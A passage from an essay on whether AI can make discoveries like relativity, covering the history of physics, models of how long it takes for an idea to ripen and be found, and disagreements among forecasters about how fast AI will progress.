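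| Search | Long attempts along known lines | 14 million tokens for the core algorithm | Months of work by an expert and a model |

The most famous result required the least revision of existing beliefs, since most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. The other two contradicted the expected answers, but they didn't require anyone to change what they meant by a distance or an algorithm, the way physicists after 1905 had to change what they meant by time.

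New results in mathematics normally use mathematics that is already known. In May, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested that results like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture might be rare, partly because the mathematics it needed was already known, but by September he had changed his mind. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics. The 99% is a guess, but if it is roughly right, only recombining known results does not distinguish AI from most mathematicians.

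Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 shortly before Alpöge announced one, though he adds that many of them rarely update their numbers. A 940-page human attempt by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, but readers using AI found problems in it within hours, so there is no sign that anyone else was about to succeed.

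All three results support the view that great discoveries can come from ingredients already in print. They also show that AI can do what Poincaré called discernment, picking the few useful combinations from enormously many. But this is easier in mathematics than in physics, because a proof can confirm that a combination works. Einstein had no such check when he wrote down the right tensor in 1912, and he rejected it.

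### Physics and the empty cell

AI's results in physics have been more modest. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into three rough categories, with examples from both people and AI.

| Category | Examples by people | Examples by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting how proteins fold and what the weather will do |
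| New equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | ? |

Shalyt and colleagues also think that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles without knowing any laws, Kepler found laws that fitted the data, and Newton derived those laws from principles. Early AI programs such as BACON looked for equations, but the best-known recent systems predict very accurately without giving any. They argue that such a system can't have a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because when its predictions fail, its developers adjust its parameters and have no stated principle to reject.

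Mullainathan's model of planetary orbits had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough to predict a planet's next position, rather than Newton's mechanics. Because its predictions were accurate, they didn't reveal this. Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and their colleagues found the model's many wrong laws of gravity only when they trained it a little further to give the force on a planet and looked for a formula that matched its output.

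This is a problem with training a system only to predict, and it may not apply to the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026. Those systems give explicit arguments that a computer can check line by line. Still, 17 million lines of Lean can be completely explicit without giving mathematicians the understanding that Shalyt and colleagues want from a theory.

Their categories would also have trouble separating Einstein's work on special relativity from Poincaré's. Special relativity belongs in the third category because it made a symmetry the foundation of physics, but Poincaré had already stated the relativity principle and shown that the transformations form a group. Shalyt and colleagues put general relativity in the third category too, although its mathematics had been in print since 1900. A "new framework" can therefore be new only to physics. Recombination can produce such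 a framework, so the empty cell is not evidence that recombination has reached its limit.

They admit the boundaries are blurred. The first exact solution of Einstein's equations, which Karl Schwarzschild found in late 1915, is technically just a solution, but it led physicists to black holes and changed how they understood the theory. The Riemann proof could be similar. For now it solves a stated problem, but it would become a candidate for the third category if chains of theta lifts became a general method that number theorists used for other purposes. Alpöge has already extended the proof to a broader version of the hypothesis, which is encouraging but still close to the original problem.

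Their paper also gives an example from mathematics. Over the centuries, people found many separate formulas for constants such as π. Many of these turned out to be special cases of continued fractions, and a framework called conservative matrix fields has recently unified them. The framework grew out of the Ramanujan Machine, a program that generates conjectures about constants. The program supplied the formulas, but people took the decisive step of noticing the structure behind them. The result is still probably the closest their paper comes to an AI entry in the third category.

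### Solving a problem and choosing one

Erdős, Riemann, and Impagliazzo and Paturi posed the questions behind the three mathematical results. The model in OpenAI's release of 6 October also worked on questions people had already posed, but on a larger scale. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, counts 372 major open problems solved and notes that the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If both figures refer to the same list, people gave it more than 3,700 problems.

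Choosing good questions is a large part of research. Shalyt and colleagues call asking the right questions the critical skill that AI lacks, and King thinks people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Models do choose smaller questions while they work. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it made progress on the share of zeros instead, and in the autumn it chose the length of the chain. But the share of zeros was also an old problem, with a record to beat.

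Changing the concepts themselves is another kind of step. King describes two programs by Douglas Lenat from the 1970s and 1980s, AM and EURISKO, that tried to generate new concepts, and he regards that problem as unsolved. Fortnow makes a related prediction about P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He believes solving it will require new techniques that AI won't find on its own. He may be right, but he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs itself within five years.

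Skill at solving stated problems would not necessarily have led to relativity. Before 1905, the stated problem was why no experiment could detect the earth's motion through the ether, and Lorentz had a good answer that kept the ether. After 1905, the problem became how to make gravity fit special relativity, and Nordström solved it with a consistent theory that was wrong. A system that stopped once it had answered the question would have stopped at these theories. Quantum theory, however, did start from a stated problem. Physicists had been asking for forty years how to explain the radiation in a hot oven, and Planck's answer started a revolution he had not intended.

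## What the history predicts for AI discovery

AI systems have so far mostly solved problems that people set for them. Forecasts of whether they will go on to discoveries like relativity often depend on how large a step such discoveries were. The optimistic argument runs:

1. Major discoveries were short steps from results that were already available.
2. AI can take such steps cheaply and in great numbers.
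3. Therefore AI will make major discoveries.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He observes that a tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill more than luck. He adds that many of the discoveries "could have been made" years earlier, and that most don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.

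One of Amodei's examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Wolf uses the same example to support the opposite conclusion. He sees it as a case of scientists questioning what everyone believed CRISPR was for, which he thinks language models don't do.

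In 1987, researchers in Japan noticed repeated sequences, now called CRISPR, in a bacterium's DNA but did not know what they did. Biologists first linked the sequences to immunity in 2005, and an experiment confirmed the link in 2007. In 2011, Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found a second RNA molecule that the system needs. In 2012, she and Jennifer Doudna showed that they could make the system cut DNA at a site they chose. Biologists therefore spent most of those 25 years finding out what CRISPR was, and only about one year combining its parts into a tool.

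The premise that major discoveries were short steps is true by some measures and false by others. Nearly all the ingredients of special relativity were in print by June 1905, but the central idea of general relativity was still missing at the end of 1906. Several steps in quantum theory had short lead times. But both theories of relativity and quantum theory required deep revisions to existing beliefs, and Einstein's searches took years. An AI with every ingredient would still need to work out which belief to give up, and the optimistic argument about AI discovery doesn't cover how it would do so.

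AI's results in mathematics support the premise that it can take such steps with little effort, because a computer can check a proof. In physics, a theory may take almost no effort to propose but require an eclipse or a particle accelerator to test. The argument therefore works best in fields where results are easy to check. In other fields, it also needs the premise that AI can recognise the right answer before anyone has tested it.

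### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the type of reasoning that produces new principles. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. If you know that dirty water causes cholera and that people on a street drink dirty water, you can deduce that they will fall ill. If you record water quality and illness on many streets, you can infer by induction that dirty water causes cholera. Abduction means proposing a cause for something surprising, such as an outbreak on a clean street.

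Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because a system that learns by reducing its errors needs errors to reduce. Newton's theory agreed with nearly every measurement. The exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. An AI that looked for the simplest repair might also have proposed an unseen planet, since curved space would have made the theory more complicated at first.

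Deduction alone doesn't produce the theory either, because it only works out what follows from assumptions. Zahavy thinks a language model could finish the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and could catch the mistake about static fields by trying different subsets of those assumptions. But it could not deduce the equivalence principle, because that was one of the assumptions.

Zahavy thinks Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining what a falling person would feel, before any words or symbols for the idea existed. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, which means forming a hypothesis by acting on a real or imagined situation. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* contrasts it with ordinary abduction, such as a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease, which language models can do. Zahavy considers language models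 "structurally incapable" of Einstein's jump because they have never felt weight.

Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a system that learns to simulate its surroundings. He wants one in which an agent can act, like DeepMind's Genie, so that the agent could cut a lift's cable and observe what happens. A video generator isn't enough, because it only continues a scene in the most likely way.

Zahavy is right that measurements gave Einstein little reason to doubt Newton, but Einstein had a good theoretical reason, because Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicted with special relativity. Poincaré had already proposed, in his note of 5 June 1905, that gravity travels at the speed of light. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the conflict between special relativity and Newton's gravity the "forcing function" for a new theory. Zahavy concedes that an AI could find contradictions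 in the literature much as it finds bugs in code. Shalyt and colleagues suggest using these contradictions as the missing error signal. Their proposed system would adopt temporary axioms, derive the consequences, and revise the axioms whenever a contradiction appeared.

Einstein got another signal in 1907, when his first attempts to repair Newton's theory broke the rule that all bodies fall at the same rate, a conflict that a computer could have detected.

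But these signals didn't lead everyone to general relativity. Abraham, Nordström and Mie all saw that gravity needed a new theory, and Nordström found one that was consistent but wrong. Mercury's orbit was evidence against it, but in 1906 the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had attributed the discrepancy in the orbit to dust around the sun. An AI that removed contradictions one by one could easily have stopped at Nordström's theory. So Zahavy's distinction between finding an error and finding the right fix still holds despite the objection.

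His claim that the fix required physical experience is weaker. Newton's *Principia* described the falling lift in words in 1687, stating that bodies undergoing the same acceleration move relative to each other as if it were absent. Einstein extended the idea from moving bodies to all of physics, including light and clocks. He can't have got this from sensation, because nobody has ever felt a clock run slow. Particle physicists later derived the same equations without the lift thought experiment, although they already knew the result.

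Zahavy also suggests that an inventive AI may need strong beliefs about how the world should be, a point Leslie (2026) emphasises in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*. Leslie gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose religious conviction that nature is unified helped lead him to the electromagnetic field. A conviction narrows a search whether or not it is correct. Einstein's belief in unity kept him working on an unsuccessful unified theory for the last three decades of his life.

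Researchers have only begun to measure abduction in language models. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a test called Elenchos and described the models' capacity for abduction as poorly understood. The best evidence against Zahavy would be a text-only model, trained on nothing written after 1906, that found the equivalence principle. If such a model failed and a system that had the same training text and also a world model succeeded, that would strongly support him.

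### Wolf's obedient students

Wolf blames how developers train and test models. He argues that they reward answers to questions that already have answers, so they get models that act like obedient students, or "yes-men on servers" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that no expert expected, the 37th of one game. Wolf considers even this move a top student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He thinks a breakthrough like Einstein's would be more like inventing Go.

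Hassabis holds AI to a similar standard. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He would want to see several inventions, such as a game as elegant as Go, before considering a system a candidate for general intelligence.

Shalyt and colleagues explain how training could cause the obedience. Developers reward responses that people approve of. This pulls a model towards the consensus, and revolutionary work looks wrong to people who share it. Djajadikerta adds that automated research systems often judge their own ideas by simulated peer review, where an unfamiliar framing of a problem would probably score badly.

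AI has already contradicted the experts by disproving Erdős's conjecture, but people had posed the question, and the answer changed no basic concept.

A better reply is that developers can tell a model to doubt. In 1905, three beliefs could not all be true: that the laws of physics are the same for all steadily moving observers, that the speed of light doesn't depend on its source, and that time is the same for everyone. Physicists who dropped the first ended up with something like Lorentz's ether. Einstein tried dropping the second, but abandoned the theory of light that resulted. Dropping the third gives special relativity. A program that dropped each belief in turn would have reached Einstein's choice by its third attempt, and would not have needed courage to do so. The hard part was putting universal time on the list, because few people thought of it as an assumption. Poincaré was an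 exception, and had questioned it in print in 1902.

Real lists are longer, though. If a field has 200 background beliefs and a discovery requires dropping one, there are 200 cases to try. If it requires dropping three, there are 1,313,400. Someone has to judge which to pursue, and Shalyt and colleagues consider this judgment the main bottleneck. They think the best physicists have an intuition for which ideas are worth the effort but rarely write it down, so AI has little to learn it from.

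Krenn and Champion (2026) propose translating aims such as curiosity, surprise and novelty into objectives that a computer can calculate. Developers could then reward these instead of agreement. That would answer Wolf's complaint about incentives, but a system rewarded for surprise would also have been rewarded for reporting N-rays, which do not exist.

Scientists sometimes need to hold on to an idea despite evidence against it. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that every atom's weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5 times hydrogen's, seemed to refute him. In the twentieth century physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, and that each isotope's weight is close to a whole number. Patel, discussing this case with Nielsen, concludes that scientists have to pursue several research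 programmes at once, because nobody can tell beforehand which exception matters.

Wolf therefore seems right about how models behave by default, but that behavior reflects a choice about how to train them more than a limit on what they can do. His case would be much stronger if models kept solving more problems for years while experts adopted none of the questions the models raised.

### Ripening and search

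Both sides concentrate on the discoverer's last step, but simultaneous discoveries suggest that science may spend more time waiting for what that step requires. Patel argues from the case of Darwin and Wallace that if nobody has an idea for centuries and then two people have it independently, something they needed had probably been missing.

The time to a discovery consists of ripening, which lasts until the final ingredient is published, and search, which lasts from then until someone makes the discovery. If a ripe idea has a constant chance of being found each year, the average wait for the first discoverer equals the average gap between the first and the second. Heisenberg's lead of about six months over Schrödinger therefore suggests a search of very roughly six months. This method probably underestimates typical search times, because someone who is years behind the first discoverer usually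 hears about the discovery and stops.

The dates of individual cases give another estimate. In the table, an outside ingredient is one that the discoverer did not supply.

| Discovery | Last outside ingredient | Discovery made | Most that faster search could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Lyell's geology, 1833 | 1838 | 5 years |
| Planck's formula | Rubens's measurements, 7 October 1900 | 19 October 1900 | 12 days |
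| Special relativity | Lorentz's full account of local time, 1895 | 1905 | 10 years |
| Bohr's atom | Rutherford's nucleus, 1911 | 1913 | 2 years |
| General relativity | Minkowski's spacetime, 1908 | 1915 | 7 years |
| Matrix mechanics | Kramers's formula, 1924 | 1925 | 1 year |
| Electron spin | Pauli's two-valued property, January 1925 | October 1925 | 9 months |
| CRISPR editing | The second RNA molecule, 2011 | 2012 | 1 year |

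The median time saved is about a year and a half. This figure is rough because it depends on judging in hindsight which ingredient was the last one needed. A more capable searcher might also need fewer ingredients. If Fizeau's 1851 experiment was enough for special relativity, as de Lange and Raab's derivation implies, the possible time saved on that discovery rises from 10 years to 54.

The table also leaves out neglected subjects, where faster search could save decades, as it might have with Mendel's ratios. AI search should therefore help most on subjects that few people study.

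The time saved can add up along a chain of discoveries. Suppose a tireless reader had found special relativity in 1895 and then Minkowski's geometry. General relativity would still have needed the tensor calculus that Ricci and Levi-Civita set out in 1900. Unless the reader had also invented that calculus, general relativity could have arrived at most 15 years early, which is about twice the saving in the table.

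If AI makes ripening m times as fast and search k times as fast, the total time becomes

ripening/m + search/k.

Special relativity took 18 years from the Michelson-Morley experiment, with about 8 years of ripening and 10 of search. Instant search would have cut this to 8 years, making the discovery 2.25 times as fast. CRISPR took 25 years, with about 24 of ripening, so instant search would have made it only 1.04 times as fast. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would have required AI to shorten CRISPR's ripening to two and a half years, even with instant search.

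He expects AI to do this as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents measurement methods. But he notes that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and that some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that more intelligence would help them much, except in building a bigger accelerator. For reasons like these, he is very sceptical that AI could produce a hundred years of progress in one year.

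DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on decades of earlier work. Hassabis says it learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over thirty or forty years, and that these were "just about enough". Nielsen estimates that collecting such structures cost several billion dollars and calls AlphaFold mainly a story of data acquisition.

AI can produce the ingredients for a mathematical breakthrough without a laboratory, as it did with one used in the Riemann proof, so developing them may soon take only weeks. A new ingredient in physics may still require an instrument that takes ten years to build.

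### Ten thousand copies of one searcher

AI can also find ideas that people would have missed. In the Poisson model of simultaneous discovery, where μ is the average number of people who find a ripe idea, the share of ripe ideas that nobody finds is e^(−μ). The lists of famous multiples suggested that μ was not far from 1, and at μ = 1 people miss 37% of ripe ideas. Raising μ to 3 would cut this share to 5%, and raising it to 10 would cut it to about 0.005%.

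These figures assume that every idea gets the same attention and that searchers succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model are not independent, because they were trained on the same text and rate the same ideas as promising. Random word choice makes their answers differ, but if one copy rejects an idea as unpromising, another ten thousand may reject it too.

In the third column of the table, people contribute a μ of 1 and copies of one model contribute the rest, but the model can't find 20% of the ideas however often it tries. In the last column, the searchers are independent but attention is uneven, and μ follows the exponential distribution that fitted Merton and Barber's list better.

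| Average μ | Missed, independent searchers | Missed, copies with a 20% blind spot | Missed, uneven attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 7% | 9% |

For the copies, μ is the average over the ideas that the model can find. With a blind spot, adding copies can't reduce the missed share below 7.4%, which is 20% of the 37% that people miss. The 20% is a made-up figure, and nobody has measured the real one for scientific ideas. But even a much smaller blind spot would soon matter more than the number of copies.

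Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model and suggests training groups of them for different tasks. Patel suggests giving AI researchers different starting biases, as Einstein had his thought experiment about acceleration. This has worked in chess, where Zahavy and his colleagues found in 2024 that a deliberately varied group of AlphaZero players solved more puzzles than a uniform group.

AI may also narrow what people look for. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but together they covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful. If so, AI would raise μ most for ideas that people were already likely to find.

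### Forecasts that depend on the size of steps

Step size also matters for predicting progress in AI itself, because AI research consists of discoveries. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, Hassabis said in May 2026 he expected human-level AI "around 2030, plus or minus a year". By October, The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years. He has also said he would not be surprised if it still needed a few breakthroughs as important as deep reinforcement learning or the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

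Those two breakthroughs came about four years apart, in 2013 and 2017. If two more are needed and they arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of getting both within three years is 17%. If AI makes research four times as fast, the chance is 80%. If none are needed, scaling up current systems may be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a predicted date depends on assumptions about the remaining steps.

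Since about 2011, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has estimated a roughly 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he has become more confident over time. But he is forecasting what he calls minimal AGI, a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Most people could not have discovered relativity, so his forecast could come true before Hassabis's system exists.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovation consists mostly of many small gains. He thinks AI research depends no more on large advances than other fields do, because citations are spread about as unevenly among its papers as among theirs. This is decent evidence against the possibility that one secret idea would put a single laboratory far ahead. But physics has a similar citation pattern and still produced relativity, and citations are a poor measure of how much a paper changed earlier ideas. Hanson's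 view gains support whenever rival laboratories match a new method within weeks. It would lose support if a single idea gave one laboratory a large lead for a year or more.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagree about whether AI's effects will arrive gradually. Christiano expects that before any very powerful system exists, a somewhat worse one will already have changed the economy. He expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Yudkowsky expects abrupt changes as AI crosses certain thresholds, and points out that fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had enormous consequences.

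Christiano and Yudkowsky rarely agreed on a test of their views, but in 2021 they compared odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in 2025, so anyone who had trusted the two men equally should have moved to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, which is a modest shift based on a single forecast.

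Relativity supports either side, depending on what you measure. Lorentz's theory made the same predictions about electricity and light before Einstein's did, so it was the kind of slightly worse predecessor Christiano would expect. The concept of time changed suddenly, but most of the practical effects took decades, so a sudden change in ideas need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

Christiano's view predicts that AI will revise minor assumptions in narrow fields before it revises anything as basic as the concept of time, with such revisions becoming steadily more common. Yudkowsky's view fits better with a long period in which AI solves problems without revising any assumptions, followed by deep revisions in several fields within a year.

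If AI produces no new physics, it may be because the remaining theories are too complex to find or need experiments that nobody can yet do, rather than because AI is weak at discovery. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing this by giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems found simple theories there, and rediscovered historical theories that researchers had withheld, but still produced nothing comparable about the real world, this explanation would probably be right.
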